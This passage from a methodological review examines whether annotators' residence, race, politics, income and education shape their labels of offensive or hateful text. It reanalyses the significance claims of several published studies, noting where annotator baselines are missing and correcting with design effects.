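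Even if the finding about sensationalism is statistically sound, it may be hard to separate from party affiliation. Republicans also used that label relatively often, and the study had only three of them. If all three lived in rural areas, the rural and Republican results could largely be the same. Workers also didn't agree much about sensationalism in general. The average kappa between pairs of workers was 0.23, so two people from the same kind of place might easily have disagreed.

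The test also did not account for which posts each worker saw. The posts came in batches of 25, and some batches may have been more lurid than others.

### Why 3,000 judgments are not 3,000 observations

The team's test treated the roughly 3,000 judgments for each label as independent, although they came from 34 people who made about 88 each. The test also ignored differences in how readily each person tended to apply the label.

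Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of judgments per person and r is the correlation between judgments by the same person. An r of 0 means that knowing one of a worker's answers doesn't help predict the others, while an r of 1 means that each worker gives the same answer every time. Leaving out annotator baselines makes a standard error too small by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

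The study does not report r. If we assume it is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 87 × 0.1, or 9.7. For comparing groups, the 3,000 judgments then carry about as much information as 309 independent ones. Dividing chi-squared by the design effect gives a rough correction. The largest V for residence, 0.15, implies a chi-squared of about 67.5 (0.15² × 3,000), and the largest chi-squared for ideology was 222.5. The table shows both after correction for different values of r. Each threshold is the value that chi-squared would exceed only 5 per cent of the time if the groups did not differ.

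| Assumed r | Design effect | Largest residence effect (threshold 7.81) | Largest ideology effect (threshold 9.49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67.5 | 222.5 |
| 0.05 | 5.35 | 12.6 | 41.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| 0.25 | 22.75 | 3.0 | 9.8 |

With r at 0.1, the ideology effect is still clearly significant, but the largest residence effect is not. With r at 0.05, the largest residence effect is significant, though the smallest (a V of 0.08) is not. The largest residence effect stops being significant at an r of about 0.09, and we can't tell from the published figures whether the true value is above or below that. An r of about 0.25 would account for the change that Maurer and colleagues found when they added annotator baselines to Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings. Those ratings were on a five-point scale rather than yes-or-no answers, so the figure may not carry over. If it did,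 the residence effect would be far below the threshold for significance and the ideology effect only just above it.

Unequal workloads would increase the design effect. If ten of the workers made 200 judgments each and the other 24 shared the remaining 1,000, it would be about 15.6 instead of 9.7 with r at 0.1, because more of the evidence would depend on the habits of a few people.

The ideology result has its own weakness, since only one worker was "very conservative". If that person had applied "speculation" to 90 per cent of posts and everyone else to 40 per cent, this alone would have produced a chi-squared of about 87. One unusual worker probably isn't the whole explanation, because the label was most common among the 11 centrists. *Whose truth is it anyway* also provides independent evidence that politics matters in this kind of task. In its preregistered experiment in the Netherlands,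 and a close replication in the United States, annotators' ideology and political knowledge could affect how they judged political stances.

The study sorted 34 people into eight income brackets, two of which contained one person each. By the same calculation, with r at 0.1, an association between income and a label would have needed a V of about 0.21 to be significant, higher than any of the figures for residence. Failing to find an association would therefore have been weak evidence that income makes no difference.

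Researchers who have the individual labels can estimate r instead of assuming it. *iNews* (2025), a study of emotional reactions to news, shows one way to do this. It uses a statistical model with a term for each news item and a baseline for each person, and r is roughly the share of the variation that the baselines account for. A similar model of the election labels would also allow for workers having seen different posts.

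### Rural and urban workers judging everyday rules

*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) compared a larger group of American workers on a less political subject. The researchers collected everyday rules of behaviour, such as that it is good to care for the elderly, and asked workers several questions about them. Of the 137 workers in the project, about half lived in suburbs, and the rest were evenly divided between rural and urban areas. To compare workers by background, the researchers had 50 workers label each of 400 rules.

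Workers from more urban places expected more people to agree with a rule. For a difference of one standard deviation in how urban a worker's home was, the coefficient was 0.065 for agreement with the rule as a whole and 0.085 for agreement with its verdict on the action. If the units are steps on the five-step scale that workers used, urban workers' estimates of agreement were higher than rural workers' by about a quarter of a step at most.

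The researchers found no significant association between residence and two other labels. One was a judgment of the action, from very bad to very good. The instructions told workers to record the judgment that the rule already expressed, not their own, so the result suggests that rural and urban workers understood the rules in much the same way, not that they share the same morals. This makes misunderstanding a less likely source of the other differences. The other label was how much cultural pressure workers, or people they knew, felt about the action, which comes closer to a personal viewpoint.

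The difference in expected agreement is harder to interpret. The question asked what portion of people would probably agree, so urban workers may just have had a different idea of what other people think. But the researchers also intended workers to use this answer to show their own disagreement with a rule, so the labels may mix guesses about others with personal opinions.

These results have the same statistical problem as the election study. Workers gave 50 labels for each of 400 rules, or 20,000 in total, an average of at least 146 per worker. The researchers controlled for the rule or action, but the controls they list do not include annotator baselines. Even with r at 0.05, leaving those out would make the standard errors nearly three times too small. The reported significance is therefore overstated, and the association with residence might not remain significant after a correction.

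In *Social Chemistry 101*, workers' social class had no significant association with any of the four labels. Income had one significant association (a coefficient of −0.027), with better-paid workers expecting slightly less agreement with the rules. The paper's discussion describes the opposite relation, so this result deserves little weight.

### Studies that recorded where annotators lived

In *Community Needs and Assets*, Chowdhury, Sharma and KhudaBukhsh (2024) also asked annotators about their communities, though residence was not the subject of the study. Mechanical Turk workers read 3,511 Reddit conversations and decided whether each described something a community needed, something valuable it already had, or neither. About half of the annotators came from small cities and rural towns. All the conversations came from forums about cities, including New York, Jacksonville and Oklahoma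 City, so many annotators were judging life in places very unlike their own.

Chowdhury and colleagues had a good opportunity to compare labels by residence but did not. One post complained about paying $2,500 a month to live in a grimy city and said that homeowners in the Midwest often paid less on their mortgages, but it also praised New York's food, culture and careers. One annotator labelled it a need, another an asset, and the third "other". An annotator used to small-town rents might well notice different things in that post from one used to New York's. Chowdhury and colleagues suggested that personal experience may have contributed to the annotators' disagreement, which was considerable (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45). They used the majority label, and a graduate student settled three-way ties. Their category also combines small cities with rural towns, so comparing the groups would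 not isolate rural annotators.

*Reading between the Lines* (2025), on communication gaps between cultures, included "urban" and "rural" as options in its background questions for annotators from the United States, Mexico and India. Such questions are therefore practical outside America too.

Information about where annotators live is often limited to their country. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of how research papers from 2018 to 2025 describe their annotators, checks whether each paper reports the annotators' country of residence. Maurer and colleagues examined annotator traits in four larger datasets, including country in one dataset but not urban or rural residence in any. A country label would put an office worker in Delhi and a farm worker in Kannauj in the same group.

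A small study may also have good reasons not to analyse or publish such details. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had three annotators in each country. Its researchers reported backgrounds only for each country's team, because more detail might have identified individuals, and said the panels were too small to attribute disagreement to particular traits. The same caution would suit the election study, which had five annotators from metropolitan areas.

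Existing data may allow a much better test of residence. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a sentiment dataset published by Díaz and colleagues in 2018. Its 1,481 annotators each labelled about 41 examples, and the dataset also records their income and whether they lived in a rural, suburban or urban area. With 41 labels per person and r again at 0.1, the design effect is only 5, so the roughly 60,000 labels would be equivalent to about 12,000 independent ones. That is nearly 40 times as many as in the election study, mainly because the labels came from far more people.

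## Race, politics and judgements of toxic language

Research on race and politics provides the strongest evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. Most studies that recorded where annotators lived had too few people to show whether location made a difference. The studies of race and politics have used larger groups, and often items chosen because they were likely to divide people. Their labels concern toxic language, a loose term for posts that are hateful, insulting or disrespectful.

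### Three kinds of post

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. In one, 641 workers rated the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as one asking why there was no white history month. Five were inoffensive posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. The other five, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swear words but attacked nobody.

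The workers rated how offensive and how racist they personally found each post. About 85 per cent were white and 13 per cent Black, and liberals outnumbered conservatives roughly two to one. They then answered questions measuring seven attitudes. One question measuring racist beliefs was whether they agreed that discrimination against racial minorities was no longer a problem in the United States.

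The table shows how strongly each attitude, and conservative politics, correlated with the ratings. A dash means that the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Annotator's attitude or politics | Anti-Black posts, offensive | Anti-Black posts, racist | Posts with swearing, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – |
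| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.11 |

Conservatives tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, and the swearing more offensive. Averaged over all the posts, these differences would partly cancel out. Associations were much weaker for the posts in African American English. Workers with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist (a correlation of 0.09), but no attitude was significantly associated with how offensive people found them.

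Race made a modest difference to how offensive workers found the anti-Black posts. On a five-point scale, Black workers gave them an average offensiveness of 3.85 and white workers 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black worker would rate these posts as more offensive than a randomly chosen white worker would about 58 per cent of the time. Black and white workers did not differ significantly in how racist they found the same posts, or in how offensive they found posts in African American English. The gap between women and men on the anti-Black posts was about as large as the racial gap (d = 0.32).

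These figures are more trustworthy than those from the election study because Sap and colleagues averaged each worker's ratings for each kind of post, so every worker counted once and the correlations are based on 641 people.

In their other study, which was closer to ordinary crowdsourcing, 173 workers rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers rated each post. The researchers included annotator baselines in the analysis, but the model they describe has no term for individual posts. Workers with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts. Conservatives gave higher ratings to posts in African American English, which in this study could also contain swearing or slurs. Neither race nor gender was significantly associated with the ratings of any kind of post.

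The attitude effects were weaker in this study, and some found in the larger group disappeared. The researchers had cut each attitude scale to a single question, which measures an attitude less reliably, and had about a quarter as many participants.

### Why attitudes predicted more than race

Race only weakly predicted the attitudes of the 641 workers. Being Black had a correlation of −0.19 with racist beliefs, while being conservative had a correlation of 0.70.

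If race affects offensiveness ratings only through racist beliefs, we can predict the correlation between race and ratings by multiplying the correlation between race and racist beliefs (−0.19) by the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings (−0.51), which gives about 0.10. The observed gap of 0.30 standard deviations is also equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, because the sample had so few Black workers. The same calculation for conservative politics predicts a correlation of −0.36, and the observed figure was −0.37. Race would account for about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings, and racist beliefs for about 26 per cent.

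This close match does not prove that attitudes cause the ratings. The workers answered the attitude questions last, so rating the posts could have influenced their answers. The questions on racist beliefs also cover much the same opinions as the posts, so the answers and the ratings largely measure the same thing. Someone who agrees that minorities have received more than they deserve will probably not object to a post complaining that white people get no government benefits for being white.

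The questions on traditionalism overlap less with the ratings of swearing, because they covered obedience, self-discipline, customs and respect for elders, and did not mention language. The correlation of 0.25 between traditionalism and ratings of swearing may therefore be a better guide to how far a general outlook affects labels.

### Annotators from the groups under discussion

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35 by identity: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither group.

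The table compares each group's odds of applying a label with those of the control pool. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Attack on identity | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are very small. If the control pool called 10 per cent of comments identity attacks, an odds ratio of 1.10 would put the LGBTQ pool's figure at 10.9 per cent. The screening may have made the pools more alike, because the recruitment company kept the candidates who scored highest for answering questions about toxicity "correctly".

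The reported significance is also doubtful. Goyal and colleagues included rater identifiers in their model, but the reported tests have too few degrees of freedom for the model to have estimated a separate baseline for each of the hundreds of raters. If there were 500 raters, each would have given 765 ratings on average. Even a correlation of 0.05 between ratings by the same person would then make the true standard errors about six times the reported ones. With errors that large, only the African American pool's higher odds of seeing threats would remain significant.

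The table also covers all 25,500 comments, so it does not show how each group judged comments about itself. The ratings of some individual comments reveal more. One commenter pointed out that a news story had not mentioned that a killer was black and the victims white, and claimed this was only an observation. All five African American raters called the comment toxic, but none of the control raters did. The split was reversed for another commenter's sarcastic remark that a man was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist, which only the five control raters found toxic.

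The LGBTQ pool produced similar examples. All of its raters judged as toxic a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, while all the control raters judged it non-toxic. Four of the five control raters, but no LGBTQ rater, called a mock quotation toxic in which Jesus tells people to love their neighbour unless he is gay. In these cases, the control raters missed an insinuation or mistook mockery of prejudice for prejudice. Such errors are closer to misreading the item than to a difference in values. They also push ratings in opposite directions, which helps to explain why the average ratings hardly differ.

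Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the comments with the largest gaps, so they are not typical. When either group was compared with the control pool, about 12 per cent of comments had average toxicity ratings at least one point apart on a four-point scale. Some of these gaps are due to chance. If individual ratings of a contentious comment have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two five-person panels from the same pool will differ by a point or more about 11 per cent of the time.

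Of the comments with these large gaps, 71 per cent mentioned identity, compared with about 50 per cent of those with no gap. The researchers take this as support for using annotators from the groups concerned. But they had selected two thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71 per cent is only slightly more than we would expect. It is clearer that comments on which the pools agreed completely mentioned identity less often.

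### Separating the comment from the annotator

A high rating may mean that a comment is hateful or that the annotator is quick to see hate. Item response theory, which was developed largely for educational testing, separates the two. An exam result depends on the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and similar models can also account for how strict the examiner is.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied such a model to 50,000 social media comments rated by about 10,000 people. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment, including how disrespectful, dehumanising or violent it was. For any two neighbouring points on a rating scale, the model is

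log(probability of the higher rating / probability of the lower) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ accounts for differences between questions, since fewer comments call for genocide than show disrespect. The annotator's threshold, α, is an annotator baseline with the sign reversed, so people with a high threshold are less likely to rate a comment as hateful. The last term, τ, allows some steps on the scale to be harder to reach than others.

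Suppose θ is 1.0, δ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5. For an annotator with a threshold of −0.3, the total is 0.6 and the odds of the higher rating are about 1.8 to 1. With a threshold of 0.4, the total is −0.1 and the odds are about 0.9 to 1.

The model can separate θ from α because each annotator rates several comments and each comment has several annotators. If an annotator consistently rates comments higher than others rate the same comments, the model lowers that annotator's threshold. If annotators with high thresholds give a comment high ratings, the model estimates that the comment is more hateful.

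To test whether thresholds depended on the target, Sachdeva and colleagues fitted the model separately to comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, then compared the two thresholds of each of 4,276 annotators who had rated both. With the comment's hatefulness held constant, the median Black annotator's odds of giving a higher hate rating were 1.42 times as great when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white annotator, the ratio was 0.97. The difference between Black and white annotators was clearly significant, and a few annotators who rated many comments could not have produced it, because the test compared people rather than ratings.

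In a further model covering eight racial groups, Black, white, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were significantly more likely to see hate in comments targeting their own group. Latino annotators were not, even though the sample included many of them. Since white annotators also showed the effect, it appears to come from belonging to the targeted group, and not only from belonging to a minority.

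Individuals varied widely. Many Black annotators were more sensitive to comments about white people, and many white annotators to comments about Black people, but most individual differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers relied on annotators to say whom a comment targeted, and the annotators did not always agree.

Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling these differences bias, but they do not treat all sensitivities as equally desirable. They suggest training majority-group annotators to notice what members of the targeted group notice, partly so that minority annotators do not have to read all the abuse about their own groups. This aim is prescriptive and would not suit a descriptive dataset.

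### Measuring polarization

Agreement statistics do not distinguish annotators who are scattered across a scale from annotators who have split into two camps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*, use a measure that does. It looks for more than one peak in the histogram of ratings. In this invented example, ten women and ten men rate how offensive a comment is:

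| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Men | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.43 |

The counts should fall or stay level on both sides of the highest bar. In the bottom row they rise again, and the largest rise is from 3 to 6. Dividing that rise by the height of the highest bar, 7, gives a polarization of 0.43. Each sex has only one peak and scores 0, so gender explains the split. If four people had chosen each of the five ratings, agreement would be poor but polarization would be 0.

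Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos calculate this for each group on each sufficiently polarized item, average the results, and compare the average with that of randomly formed groups of the same size. A value near zero means that a group is about as divided as a random set of annotators.

They applied the method to four datasets. One contains 626 posts from Sap and colleagues. Another, by Kumar and colleagues, contains more than 100,000 comments labelled for toxicity. The other two, DICES-350 and DICES-990, contain conversations with chatbots, which annotators checked for racism among other things. These are the significant results for race and gender:

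| Dataset | Race or ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Sap | Black −0.30, white 0.14 | Men 0.09, women −0.18 |
| Kumar | White −0.04 | Men 0.03, women −0.03 |
| DICES-350 | African American −0.04, Asian 0.07 | None |
| DICES-990 | African American 0.09, Latino −0.13, white −0.12, other 0.08 | Men 0.03, women −0.02 |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that race is the strongest and most consistent source of polarization. It appears in all four datasets, but its direction varies. The value for African American annotators is negative in one DICES dataset and positive in the other, while the value for white annotators is positive in the Sap data and negative elsewhere. The significant results for gender all have the same direction, although the values are mostly tiny.

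The signs are also hard to interpret. According to the paper's text, a positive value means that a group's members agree with each other but differ from other groups, whereas the printed formula would give such a group a negative value. We can therefore tell that two groups have opposite signs, but not which is more united.

Some of the results rest on very little data. The largest value in the full results, 0.53 for transgender annotators in the Kumar data, comes from 31 annotations. In the Sap data, each post had only two Black annotators. With two annotators, the measure can show only complete polarization or none, so ratings of 1 and 2 count as none and ratings of 1 and 3 count as complete.

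The African American result in DICES-350 is based on 9,077 annotations but, judging by the counts, these came from only 29 people, who each rated the same 313 conversations. The significance test shuffles the annotations of each conversation separately, which treats one person's answers to different conversations as unrelated. A few people with unusual rating habits could therefore make the whole group look distinctive, despite the large number of annotations.

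Annotators in the Kumar data also reported whether they had been targets of toxic comments. Those who reported being targets scored 0.03, and the others scored −0.06. This suggests that personal experience may divide annotators in ways that race and gender do not capture.

Much of the polarization remained whichever traits Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos used to group people. Traits that datasets usually record, such as race, gender and age, leave a good deal of it unexplained. The researchers say that no possible grouping could explain what remains, but this is too strong if taken literally, because grouping people by their answers would always remove it. They suggest the task, its instructions or chance as causes. Individual differences of viewpoint could be another.

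The researchers also estimated how many annotators each item needs. They drew samples of different sizes and found that measured polarization became more stable as the samples grew, but stability improved little after about 20 people. Kumar's and Sap's datasets have only five or six annotators per item, so the evidence for 20 comes from the chatbot conversations, most of which were not polarized. The figure is also for a histogram of all annotators combined. A group that makes up a tenth of the annotators would contribute two of the 20, far too few for a meaningful histogram of its own.

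### Disagreement within communities

Comparing groups can hide disagreement within them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether members of the same group agree about reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves with affection or pride. Black, LGBTQ and women annotators each judged 100 posts containing a slur used against their own group.

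Agreement was low in all three communities. Averaged over the questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the homophobic slur and 0.21 for the slur against women. Annotators agreed most about whether the word was derogatory, but even on that question alpha was no higher than 0.33.

Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest that many of these disagreements were sincere. One trans person did not feel entitled to reclaim the homophobic slur because they saw it as belonging more to gay men. Someone who grew up in Nigeria had heard other slurs more often than the one against Black people. The slur against women meant different things across countries and generations.

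Some of the disagreement was probably measurement error. Annotators received no training and were not told who had written the posts or to whom. They found it hard to tell two kinds of reclamation apart. In a few posts, the word referred to a dog or a cigarette and was not a slur.

Alpha can also be low when people mostly agree. Annotators said whether they would want a post reported if its author came from outside the community, and for the slur against Black people alpha was −0.06. If 95 per cent of all answers were "yes", two people would agree about 90.5 per cent of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 90 per cent would give an alpha of about −0.05.

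Only 21 people took part, all recruited through networks for Black, queer and women researchers in AI. Chance and colleagues do not claim that the participants represent their communities. But if people this similar in education and profession disagree, one or two annotators cannot represent a whole community.

These results are compatible with differences between groups, although group membership only weakly predicts any one person's judgements. Black annotators can be more sensitive on average to attacks on Black people and still disagree about many individual posts, as they did in the data of Sachdeva and colleagues.

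### Residence and income

None of these studies compared rural and urban annotators, and only Sachdeva and colleagues reported a result for income. They found no significant difference by education, or between low-, middle- and high-income annotators, in relative sensitivity to comments about Black and white people. This result does not show whether poorer annotators see more or less hate in general, or how they would judge comments about poor people, where the findings on race would lead us to expect a difference.

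The same reasoning applies to residence. Rural annotators might react more strongly than urban ones to jokes about backward villagers, and people who have claimed benefits might react more strongly to posts calling claimants lazy. A study that uses general political posts or everyday rules of behaviour could miss these differences.

Residence may also affect labels through attitudes: if rural people are on average more traditional, they may find swearing more offensive. But the effect on labels could be very small. Suppose living in a rural area had a correlation of 0.2 with traditionalism. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between traditionalism and ratings of swearing. If residence were linked to the ratings only through traditionalism, the correlation between them would be 0.05. A study would need about 3,100 annotators to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

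The sizes of the racial differences do not carry over to differences by residence or income, because Sap and colleagues chose posts they expected to divide people by race and politics in the United States, where racial insults have a particular history. Researchers in India also cannot simply translate the attitude scales. A scale about American race relations would need a local equivalent, perhaps about caste, and villagers could misunderstand its questions as easily as the women in Kannauj misunderstood the sentences.

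Researchers can more easily copy the study's direct questions about attitudes. The smaller study by Sap and colleagues used only one question for each attitude. A few such questions in the election study, put to many more people, could have helped show whether rural workers' readiness to call posts sensationalist had more to do with politics than with where they lived.

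## Income, education and class in four reanalysed datasets

Researchers have compared richer and poorer annotators much less often than Black and white ones, but several large datasets record income, education or perceived social standing. So far, none of these traits has shown a clear effect of its own on how offensive or hateful people find a post. Education may affect labels in some other tasks, and a moderate difference between the poorest annotators and everyone else could easily go undetected in these datasets.

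### Education in the four POPQUORN tasks

Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness ratings are part of a larger dataset, POPQUORN, which has 45,000 labels from 1,484 Americans on Prolific. The researchers chose four tasks that ranged from fairly objective to highly subjective, and gave each to a different group of people. The last column of the table compares people with a college or graduate degree to people with only a high school diploma.

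| Task | People | Labels | Reported difference by education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating how offensive Reddit comments are, from 1 to 5 | 262 | 13,036 | None significant |
| Answering questions about a passage | 459 | 4,576 | Graduate degree: accuracy 0.060 higher (scale of 0 to 1) |
| Rewriting work emails to be more polite | 257 | 2,346 | Not reported |
| Rating how polite work emails are, from 1 to 5 | 506 | 25,042 | College degree: 0.145 lower; graduate degree: 0.135 lower |

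For the offensiveness task, Pei and Jurgens selected many borderline comments because they expected background to matter most for those. Besides the gap between Black and Asian annotators, they found that white annotators gave ratings 0.10 points lower than Asian annotators. People aged 60 to 64 rated the comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. The education comparison rests on only 171 annotators with a college education and 85 without, according to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), which reused the ratings.

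Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with scores from the earlier dataset that had supplied the comments. The correlation was 0.66 for white annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. The researchers concluded that the earlier scores probably came mostly from white people.

The number of ratings could explain this gap just as well. About three quarters of the annotators were white, so a typical comment had six or seven ratings from white people and often only one from a Black or an Asian person. If we treat the agreement of 0.29 as the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of the mean of 6.5 ratings at 0.73. Correlations with an outside score are proportional to the square root of reliability, so a single rating should correlate with the earlier scores at about 0.66 × √(0.29/0.73), or 0.42, even if race made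 no difference.

In the question-answering task, people highlighted the part of a passage that answered a question, or said that it had no answer. Those with graduate degrees were more accurate than those with only a high school diploma. People often found the right answer but highlighted too much text around it, so some of the lost accuracy was not due to misunderstanding. The analysis leaves out stable differences between annotators, but this matters less here because each person answered only ten questions. The graduates' advantage would remain statistically significant unless those differences accounted for more than about 22 per cent of the variation left after allowing for differences between questions.

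The best evidence in POPQUORN that education affects a subjective label comes from the politeness ratings. Annotators imagined receiving each email from a colleague, and those with more education rated the same emails as less polite. Pei and Jurgens suggest that this reflects social status, which tends to rise with education. Office experience could also explain it, since people who read such emails every day may expect more courtesy.

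The politeness analysis also left out annotator baselines, but its results may hold after a correction because it had 506 people and reported large effects. If stable differences between people accounted for a quarter of the remaining variation, as they seem to for offensiveness, the gap between college graduates and people with a high school diploma would still be significant, at about 2.6 standard errors. The gap for people with graduate degrees would fall just short of significance, at 1.9.

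Pei and Jurgens write that background was associated with people's ratings or performance in all four tasks, but they report no comparison by background for the rewriting task.

### A few strict annotators can look like a group difference

Leaving out annotator baselines is just as risky when researchers compare people by income. Suppose six low-income and six better-off annotators rate the same 100 comments from 1 to 5, and two of the low-income annotators happen to be strict.

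| Group | Each person's average rating | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 3.1, 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Better-off | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 | 2.1 |

If one person's ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, treating all 1,200 ratings as independent gives the 0.3-point gap a standard error of about 0.06. The gap is then five standard errors and looks certain. Comparing the twelve people instead gives a standard error of 0.23, which makes a 0.3-point gap unremarkable. Without the two strict annotators, the low-income group would average 2.05, slightly below the better-off group.

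In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (2022), Biester, Sharma and colleagues examined emotion ratings of 1,000 news headlines by three men and three women. The men seemed more inclined to see no emotion. To test this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the annotators into random groups, keeping each person's ratings together, and checked how often the random groups differed by more than the men and women had. The difference was not significant, and they thought one or two people with extreme habits might have produced it. Six people can be assigned to two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even a real difference would have been hard to establish.

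Biester and colleagues also found no significant gender difference in judgements of word similarity or of what a sentence implies, each with several hundred annotators. They did find a difference in the 2018 sentiment dataset by Díaz and colleagues, where men chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative" more often than women did, over the neutral and extreme ratings. They chose which difference to test after looking at charts of the data, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.02 would normally indicate. They warn against generalising from their results to other traits or to tasks more closely related to identity, such as labelling hate speech. Their method would work equally well for income and residence.

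When Maurer and colleagues refitted the POPQUORN offensiveness model, the education results changed in the same way as the race results. Without annotator baselines, people with graduate degrees rated comments 0.066 points higher than people with college degrees, a significant difference (p = 0.014). Adding baselines barely changed the estimate (0.067 points) but raised the p-value to 0.48.

### Traits that matter for particular wording

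In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues examined four English-language datasets about offensive or hateful posts and gave every annotator and every item its own baseline. They also measured more than 300 features of each post's wording, such as the number of slurs or long words, to test whether a trait mattered only for certain kinds of text, which statisticians call an interaction. For instance, older and younger people might agree about most comments but differ about those with swear words.

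The POPQUORN model estimated 455 effects, and if none of them were real, about 45 would still pass an ordinary test at the 10 per cent level. Maurer and colleagues therefore used a method that starts by assuming most effects are close to zero. It pulls small or uncertain estimates strongly towards zero and leaves large, clear ones almost unchanged. They counted an effect as surviving if zero fell outside its 90 per cent credible interval, the range that has a 90 per cent probability, under the model, of containing the true value.

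Only seven effects remained in POPQUORN, and none was a difference between annotator groups across all comments. Five concerned wording alone; for example, hateful or vulgar words were linked with higher ratings. The other two were interactions. Hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and men and women responded differently to comments that named people, such as Donald Trump.

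These interactions could reflect differences in viewpoint, but familiarity may also play a part. Pei and Jurgens suggested that older people might be less used to how people write on Reddit. An older annotator might understand a word and be shocked by it, or might not realise that it has become a mild joke among younger users.

### Income in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Of the four datasets, only the Measuring Hate Speech corpus records annotators' incomes. Sachdeva and colleagues had used it to compare sensitivity to comments about Black and white people. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues collected the ratings from American workers on Mechanical Turk in 2019 (*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, 2020). Each worker judged 26 comments for $7, and half finished within 49 minutes. The researchers estimated each worker's strictness with a reliability of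 94 per cent, which indicates that workers differ consistently in how strictly they rate.

Few of the annotators were very poor. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) reports that 375 annotators had incomes below $10,000, or 4.7 per cent of those who answered the question. Another 42 per cent earned between $10,000 and $50,000. Only 49 annotators had left high school without a diploma.

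Maurer and colleagues found that no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own in this corpus, which suggests that neither income nor education made a large difference to hate speech ratings overall. The list of variables in their appendix omits income, probably by mistake, since it also omits religion, which appears in the results.

In one of the 15 surviving effects, the association between education and the ratings changed with the number of hedges in a comment (words such as "probably" or "maybe" that signal uncertainty). The effect was curved, so it does not mean that annotators were steadily stricter or more lenient about hedged comments the more education they had. Perhaps some annotators thought a hedge softened an insult and others thought it barely disguised one, but the data do not show how they read hedges.

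Giorgi and colleagues used the same corpus but reached a different conclusion about education. They compared the labels that different groups gave to the same posts and reported that annotators with a high school diploma tended to see more hate than others, while those with a PhD saw less. They do not mention income in their summary of the strictest and most lenient groups.

Differences between the two analyses could explain this. Giorgi and colleagues used nearly all the annotators, which gave them a better chance of detecting a real difference, whereas Maurer and colleagues kept only 1,385 after filtering. But Giorgi and colleagues tested labels without annotator baselines, and only 89 annotators had a PhD, so a dozen unusually lenient people could have shifted that group's results considerably. The difference by education may be real, but testing it properly would require the full corpus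 and a baseline for each annotator.

### Perceived status in 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries on the offensiveness of about 4,500 English comments. They also asked the annotators how they saw their own socio-economic status, because it is hard to judge a person's social position from their income without knowing how it compares with other incomes in the same country. The researchers did not analyse status themselves, but recorded it so that others could examine it as a possible confounding factor.

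Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators into two halves and fitted the same model to each, to mimic repeating the study with similar people. Care was the only annotator trait linked to the labels by itself in both halves; perceived status was not. Care is a moral value that Davani and colleagues had measured with a questionnaire. People who score high on it agree, for example, that everyone should try to comfort people going through something hard.

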